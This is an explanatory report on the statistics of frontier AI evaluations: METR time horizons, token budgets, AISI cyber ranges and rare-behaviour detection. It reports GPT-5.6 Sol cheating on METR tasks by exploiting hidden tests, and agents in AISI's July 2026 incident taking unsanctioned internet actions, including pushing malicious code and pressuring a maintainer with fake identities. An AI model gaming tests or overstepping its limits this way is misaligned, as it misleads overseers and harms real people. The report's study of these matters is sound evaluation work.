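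The instructions and solutions for about 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Leaving these tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of only five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, the success rate rose between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86%, and 50% to 100%.

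Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other problems of this type, which involve making a program run faster or a model learn better. METR therefore suspects that the difference reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose length METR overestimated, because overestimates move tasks up the list. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

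METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours reduced recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. For the second correction, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. The extrapolation is uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

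| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Every alternative in the table gives a lower figure, and the last is at the bottom of the published interval. But METR did not test every plausible change, and at least one raises the estimate. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, although a person who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, and horizons rose by 28–47%. METR excludes failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

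### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and got three estimates that differ by more than a factor of 20. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

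| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | METR gave none |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no results on several long tasks, which are the ones that show at what task length a strong model's success rate falls.

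Repeating the runs would not settle which answer is right. Suppose Sol attempts a task ten times, solving it honestly once, failing honestly three times and passing by cheating six times. The success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 25% if the evaluator discards the six cheating runs. A thousand runs in the same proportions would give the same three rates with narrower intervals. If Sol cheats every time, discarding those runs leaves nothing to analyse, however many there are.

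The treatments make different assumptions about the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures assumes that an honest attempt would have failed, which understates the capability of a model that cheats on a task it could have solved. Discarding them assumes that honest attempts would have succeeded as often as in the remaining runs, which is too generous if the model cheats mainly when it gets stuck. Counting them as successes treats cheating as equivalent to solving the task. That is hard to defend for a machine-learning problem, but easier to defend for a cyber task, where an attacker may use the same unplanned way into the target.

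All three figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs. A cheating run that nobody notices counts as a success under every treatment.

An evaluator who wants to learn what Sol can do without cheating would have to change the test by closing the loopholes, rewording the instructions or replacing the tasks. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. A new prompt might produce more attempts without cheating, but the result would not be directly comparable with older models' scores unless evaluators also ran those models on the new version.

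METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend, and judged from these that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research work. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published evaluation, but METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

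### What the data show about growth

The growth rate of horizons is more robust than any single horizon, because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

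Errors that grow with task length affect the trend. Between an early version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or about 6.5 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks enough that Opus 4.5's true horizon was 160 minutes, there would have been 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be 18% longer.

Such an error is possible because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has warned colleagues that the error could lead them to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related concern that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easier ones. Checking this would require data that METR has not released.

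The doubling time also depends on the tasks and on the starting date. METR compared its two suites:

| Models included | Older suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure uses the older suite's results for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. Over two years, doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days would multiply the horizon by about 13, 48 and 300. METR thinks the newer tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which would explain why the two suites give different results. The shorter doubling times for later starting dates suggest that growth has sped up, but they depend more on recent models, whose horizons are the least certain.

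Critics object that several growth curves fit such data. METR replies that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to fit a logistic curve, but it also means the data cannot show whether growth will level off later.

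The data also can't establish how much faster than exponential future growth might be. METR's January note gives the example of a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One parameter in the model sets how quickly successive doublings get easier, and there is little data on it. Changing that parameter alone moves the forecast arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050. METR's data therefore support rapid growth over the measured period much better than they support any particular extrapolation.

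Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially but question whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. METR's logistic model assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models in the data, and let individual tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests. Their model predicted held-out results better than the logistic one. In it, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent growth in the years when horizons rose from 2 to 30 minutes may reflect fairly small gains in ability.

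### METR's longer tasks

By February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR published new measurements on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) connect these measurements to whether AI can speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks.

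*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week of about 40 hours is longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1, so the new tasks extend the range that METR can measure without extrapolating.

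Human times remain uncertain even with the longer tasks, because most of the times in the new suite are estimates. If these estimates are as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. Timing several professionals for a week or more on each task would narrow this range but would be very expensive.

The open-ended tasks require judgement and are hard to grade automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because there are only a few such tasks, it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

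Faisal also describes a comparison that the writer Ramez Naam made using internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while company employees often assign work that depends on context and has no automatic test. That gap is far wider than the interval around any horizon that METR considers measurable, and more tasks of the same kind would not close it.

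## Successes that come only late in a run

A task that would take a person a week takes an AI agent many steps. If the agent reaches its token budget halfway through, it scores zero, the same as an agent that could never have finished. The UK's AISI has studied this problem most closely, mainly in cyberattack tests, which are dangerous-capability evaluations in the strict sense. Researchers have also studied mathematics, medicine and software work, where longer runs sometimes help a lot and sometimes hardly at all.

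### Stopped runs

A failure at a budget of 10 million tokens means only that the agent had not succeeded by then. Similarly, when a five-year medical trial ends, researchers know that each surviving patient lived for at least five years, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such observations censored and analyse them with survival analysis. In an evaluation, the event being timed is a success instead of a death, and time is measured in tokens instead of years.

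For each run, the evaluator records the token count at which the run ended and whether it ended in success. Let S(t) be the probability that a run is still unsolved after t tokens. The standard estimate, known as Kaplan–Meier, multiplies one factor for every token count t_i at which a success occurred:

S(t) = product over all t_i ≤ t of (1 − d_i / n_i)

Here n_i is the number of runs still going just before t_i, and d_i is the number that succeed at t_i. The estimated chance of success within t tokens is 1 − S(t).

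Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs at one task, five with a budget of 10 million tokens and five with 50 million. One run in each group succeeds before 10 million tokens, one at 4 million and the other at 8 million. The four remaining short runs stop at 10 million, and the other four continue. Two of these succeed, at 20 and 40 million. Dividing four successes by ten runs gives a rate of 40%, but that counts the four short runs as if they had failed at 50 million tokens. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of S at 50 million tokens is 9/10 × 8/9 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 0.4, so the estimated chance of success within that budget is 60%.

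If every run has the same budget, the estimate at any point is the share of runs solved by then. It can't extend past the longest run, so someone who wants to know what a model would achieve with 100 million tokens has to run it that long or extrapolate.

The method assumes that runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to their chance of success. A fixed budget meets this condition, but stopping runs that look stuck does not, because those runs were less likely to succeed than the ones still going. If an agent gives up or submits a wrong final answer, more tokens would not have changed the result, so the evaluator should count that run as a failure at every budget.

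A limit can also affect one model much more than another. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GLM-5.3 Flash hit the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. GLM's score therefore partly reflects how far it got in the time allowed, while GPT-6 Astra's does not.

### Cyber tasks that take more than ten million tokens

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each reran part of their private cyber suites with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. Both used compaction, which let a run continue past the amount of text the model can read at once. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

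Longer runs had rarely helped earlier models, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so another 5 points would take 100 million tokens per run.

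Whether a task counts as "solved only late" also depends on the number of runs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI reuse its cyber data in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They describe a suite of 71 tasks, with five runs per model on each. In a suite of that size, 8% is about six tasks. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task within 10 million tokens, there is a 59% chance that none of its five runs will solve it by then. Some of the late successes may therefore be on tasks that a model can solve early, but seldom does. AISI says that its samples are large enough to demonstrate the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

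### Cost per success

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run. Evaluations become expensive because they include many tasks, each run several times.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget based on the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. The following invented example has ten runs at one task and a price of $1 per million tokens. Four runs succeed, after 6, 8, 9 and 28 million tokens, and the other six never do.

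| Budget per run | Runs solved | Tokens used by all ten runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0 | 50 million | none yet |
| 10 million | 3 | 93 million | $31 |
| 20 million | 3 | 163 million | $54 |
| 30 million | 4 | 231 million | $58 |
| 50 million | 4 | 351 million | $88 |

A larger token budget lowers the cost per success as long as the extra tokens produce successes at a better rate than the average so far. After that, the cost rises, because most of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise in their data on difficult challenges, and AISI recommends using the low point to measure capability without overspending.

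The dip is a good guide to how many tokens an attacker would need if they could restart whenever a run went badly, but it is less suitable as a stopping point for a safety test. In the example, the dip falls at a budget of 10 million tokens, which misses a quarter of the successes. If the only success had come at 28 million tokens, an evaluator with a budget of 10 million would have seen no success and no dip. Averaging over many tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the easy tasks supply most of the early successes and shift the dip towards a small budget.

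### Mathematics, medicine and software

McFadyen and her co-authors tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking. Their study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, two of them AISI's cyber tests. On the other five benchmarks, they ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten runs per task and could submit answers repeatedly, but it received feedback on whether each answer was correct in only five of those runs.

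They plot the share of runs that have found a correct answer by each token count. A run still counts as a success if it later changes a correct answer, so the curve can never fall. Like pass@k, the curve is better suited to break-ins than to medical advice, where success is harder to recognise. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting only their first or last answer lowered the scores.

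The table compares the largest budget that evaluators typically use with the one in the study. Gains are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
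| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench is the clearest counterexample, because 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The study's version of FrontierMath has only 12 tasks, so its gain amounts to about one and a half tasks. The two software results are weaker evidence of a limit than they look, because the typical budgets were already large and the study less than doubled them. AISI reports in a later summary that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

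How unsuccessful runs ended helps explain the differences. A separate model stopped any run that submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs in each setting ended this way without feedback, and few ran out of tokens. A larger token budget would have done little for a model that kept repeating itself. On TerminalBench, more than a third of the unsolved runs used up their tokens, so many of those failures were censored.

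All ten models tested on the 71 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, by the study's definition. The study counts a curve as flat if it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. With five runs per task, two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to exceed that limit. A model can therefore count as "still improving" even if it gained very few successes in the second half of the budget. For a safety test, though, it is better for the definition to err in this direction.

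Longer runs also brought diminishing gains when agents tried to improve other AI models, a task close to the AI research that developers worry about. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) scored the models the agents trained. On school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and roughly the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one. Cai and colleagues saw a similar attachment to early ideas in their research tasks.

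### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 100 million tokens can make one long run or ten runs of 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by splitting each benchmark's full budget into ten equal parts and counting a task as solved if any part succeeded. The split raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, where each question stands alone. The average score rose from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench and from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

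Splitting a token budget across several short runs helps only if each run is long enough to make progress. On TerminalBench, ten runs overtook a single run only once the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared continuing a run with restarting it, at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. In continued runs, four agent systems kept finding better solutions across the whole range, but the gain from each tenfold increase in budget eventually shrank. With independent fresh attempts, that gain stayed constant. Past a certain point, an attacker would therefore do better to start again than to extend a run, provided that a fresh attempt can finish the task at all.

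Published scores often come without the information needed to judge this. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their five non-cyber benchmarks. Of these, 69% did not give the token budget and 56% did not give the number of runs per task.

### Human time, tokens and time horizons

A fixed budget does the most damage on the longest tasks. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, and found the cheapest successful run that any model had made on each one. The tokens needed rose as a power of the time the task takes a skilled person:

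tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

The relationship is loose. AISI says that a minute's task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task millions, and a week's work billions. From a minute to an hour, that is roughly a thousandfold increase in tokens for a 60-fold increase in time, which is far steeper than the exponents allow. Claude Mythos Preview also solved all six of AISI's cyber tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens per run. The data are also censored, because they omit tasks that no model solved within the budget. If these were mostly long tasks that needed many tokens, the true slope is steeper than the fitted one.

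The budget also changes AISI's cyber time horizon. AISI normally calculates it at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an estimate of eight months in November 2025. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin.

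When the budget was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the time horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Horizons also grew about 60% faster over the past year when measured at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A doubling time of four months, for example, would shrink to two and a half months.

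The 14-hour figure is uncertain. When AISI described the suite in May, its longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI also said then that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap, because the models succeeded too often. The later analysis adds a penalty to the fitted curve, which can produce a finite estimate even when the models rarely fail. The data are good evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon, but much weaker evidence for the exact number of hours.

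### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords and must reach a protected database and take data from it. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and counts how many each run completes. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced the range, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the token budget to 100 million improved the averages by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs no particular skill to get this gain, only more tokens. For Opus 4.6, a 59% gain would mean 15.6 steps, close to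 the average of 16 that AISI later published.

The best run reached step 22. The first 22 steps are 69% of the total but account for only about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need, by the paper's estimate. The later steps would therefore take an expert longer on average, so a step count can make a model look closer to finishing than it is. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

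Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The other seven runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, and at least one stopped at step 18 or earlier, even though all ten used the same model, instructions and budget.

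AISI plots each model's average with a band from its worst run to its best. The band tends to be wider with more runs, because 15 runs are more likely than five to include an unusually good or bad one. For Opus 4.5 and two other models in AISI's chart, the lines average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million. A bend in the line or a narrower band beyond 10 million may reflect only the smaller sample.

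No model has completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, the limit for some of the older models, Mythos Preview would have scored 0 out of 10. Repeating the test at that limit would have produced the same score, so ten short runs could not have replaced one long run.

### Three successes in ten, then six

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. This claim is plausible, but the two checkpoints' scores alone are weak evidence for it.

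With so few runs, the usual rule of 1.96 standard errors is unreliable. The Clopper-Pearson exact method instead uses the binomial distribution directly. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

| Result in ten attempts | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
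|---|---|
| 0 successes | 0–31% |
| 2 successes | 3–56% |
| 3 successes | 7–65% |
| 6 successes | 26–88% |

The first row matters most for a developer who wants to rule out a capability. Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible with a success rate of nearly one in three. The interval for three successes is also too wide to describe the threat from an attacker who can retry. An attacker who tries five times would succeed at least once 29% of the time at the lower end of the interval, and more than 99% of the time at the upper end.

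The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap from 26% to 65%. Fisher's exact test compares the two rates directly, starting from the total of nine successes in 20 runs. If the checkpoints were equally good, those nine would fall at random among the 20 runs. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × [C(10,0)C(10,9) + C(10,1)C(10,8) + C(10,2)C(10,7) + C(10,3)C(10,6)] / C(20,9) = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

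Chance would therefore produce such a difference more than a third of the time. But ten runs of each checkpoint were unlikely to give a clear answer. With 3 successes for the first checkpoint, the second would have needed 9 for p to fall below 0.05. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a test with ten runs each would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the conventional target, would take 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint. A full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 50 runs at that price would cost about $4,250 per checkpoint.

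The results reported for GPT-5.5 show a similar but smaller discrepancy. On 30 April AISI reported that the model had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, a figure that appears in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's May article gives 3 of 10 and doesn't explain the change. AISI may have tested a different version, since The Decoder calls the model GPT-5.5-Cyber when describing the chart in that article. It may also have made ten new runs. Two batches of ten runs from the same model, with a true success rate of 25%, would give different counts about four times in five, so chance alone could explain the difference between 2 and 3.

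### What step counts and Cooling Tower add

The average number of steps completed contains more information than a count of completed runs, because a run that fails at step 25 scores higher than one that fails at step 5. It is also the only useful score for models that never finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two open-weight models that never finished. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and ended about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro ended below Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI can't tell from such stalls whether a model lacked the skill for one particular step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

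The steps within a run are not separate experiments, though. An agent that gets stuck at step 18 also fails every later step, so ten runs provide ten independent results, not 320. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed all 32 steps in three runs and averaged about 18 in the other seven. Even if those seven runs were identical, the standard error would be about 2.2 steps, and any variation among them would increase it. The 95% interval around the checkpoint's average of 22 therefore extends at least 5 steps in each direction. Its lead of 6 steps over Opus 4.6 is probably real, but the size of that lead is very uncertain.

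McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's average levelled off below 32 steps within the 100-million-token budget. By their definition of a flat curve, this means that none of its five runs completed another step between 50 and 100 million tokens, so the extra tokens did not help the runs that were still unfinished.

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Early in 2026 the best models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint also failed to complete the range, but it got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

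This makes a real improvement between the checkpoints more likely. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the difference there has a p-value of 0.21. An exact test that combines the two ranges, but compares the checkpoints only within each range, gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is suggestive, and much stronger evidence than the 0.37 from The Last Ones alone. However, it covers only two ranges and would not show how the checkpoints compare on others.

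### A harder range

More recent models have nearly exhausted The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost complete it in AISI's later results, according to The Decoder. (In a different AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports.)

AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The agent has to take control of the research part of the network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2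 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 74% to 100% and 72% to 100%, so about a dozen runs are enough to establish a high success rate when a model never fails.

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes the fault as unrelated to the test. If so, AISI was right to treat the run as incomplete, because counting it as a failure would have lowered the score to 92% for a reason unrelated to the model.

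*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A budget of 50 million tokens, which was generous in March, would have cut off at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. AISI would then have reported a success rate of 50% or less, even though the model never failed when it had enough tokens.

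Zero Energy is an imperfect measure of the threat, even when its results are perfectly consistent. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test was easier than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. However, AISI notes that larger budgets, better scaffolds or human guidance could improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore show only what it could not do under the test conditions.

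In Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those that Irregular rates as hard, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

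## Behaviour that appears in few runs or late in a run

A dozen runs were enough for Zero Energy, but detecting rare behaviour takes many more runs, and detecting behaviour that appears only after hours of work takes longer ones. The problem is most serious for harmful behaviour that nobody requested, such as attacking real people during a hacking exercise. The main evidence comes from an incident during dangerous-capability testing at AISI in July 2026 and from the simulations that followed it.

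### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. One run misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is pass@k for a single task, with an unwanted behaviour in place of a success.

| Rate per run | Seen in 1 run | Seen in 10 runs | Seen in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
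|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost certain | 14 |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

An evaluator who has seen nothing needs the reverse calculation, which gives the highest rate that the clean runs leave plausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this bound, n clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is 26% for 10 runs, 2.4% for 122 and 0.3% for 1,000. For large n it is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. (The 31% given earlier for no successes in ten attempts is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% error on each side.)

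Under a bound of 2.4%, a company that ran such an agent 10,000 times could still see the behaviour 240 times.

The bound also assumes that the evaluator notices the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the evaluator catches only a share s of the runs in which it occurs, the chance of detecting it at least once in n runs falls to 1 − (1 − sp)^n, and the upper bound on p rises to the old bound divided by s. Ten apparently clean runs with a check that catches half the cases rule out only rates above 52%, and a check that can't detect the behaviour at all provides no bound.

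### The incident of July 2026

In late July AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

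Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of its 35 runs with Sol. Anthropic confirms the first count.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | Exact 95% interval | Chance that one run misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10–36% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1–15% | 97% |

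At these rates, ten runs would show the behaviour at least once about 90% of the time for Mythos 5 but only 25% of the time for Sol. A ten-run evaluation would therefore usually have flagged Mythos 5 and cleared Sol.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, which is weak evidence in their favour. If AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model with nine clean runs could still plausibly take unsanctioned actions in up to 28% of runs. The 8% average over all 122 runs does not describe any of the seven models.

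The number of actions is a worse measure of how often models behave this way than the number of runs in which the behaviour appears. AISI says that the 19 cases clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Once an agent had decided to approach the maintainer, it took several further actions as part of the same plan, so those actions are not separate observations of models making that decision.

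All of these rates depend on the setup. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering or explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the task look impossible within its limits. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but reports that some agents acted this way even with the right instructions.

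Commentators attribute much of the behaviour to these conditions. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules and did not break them. Willison (2026), a software developer, finds the attacks entirely unsurprising given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. Both readings are compatible with AISI's numbers, and they imply that Mythos 5's 21% rate is specific to this test and could be very different in ordinary use. But the conditions don't explain everything, because Sol's rate was far lower under broadly the same ones.

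### A security alert found what the score could not

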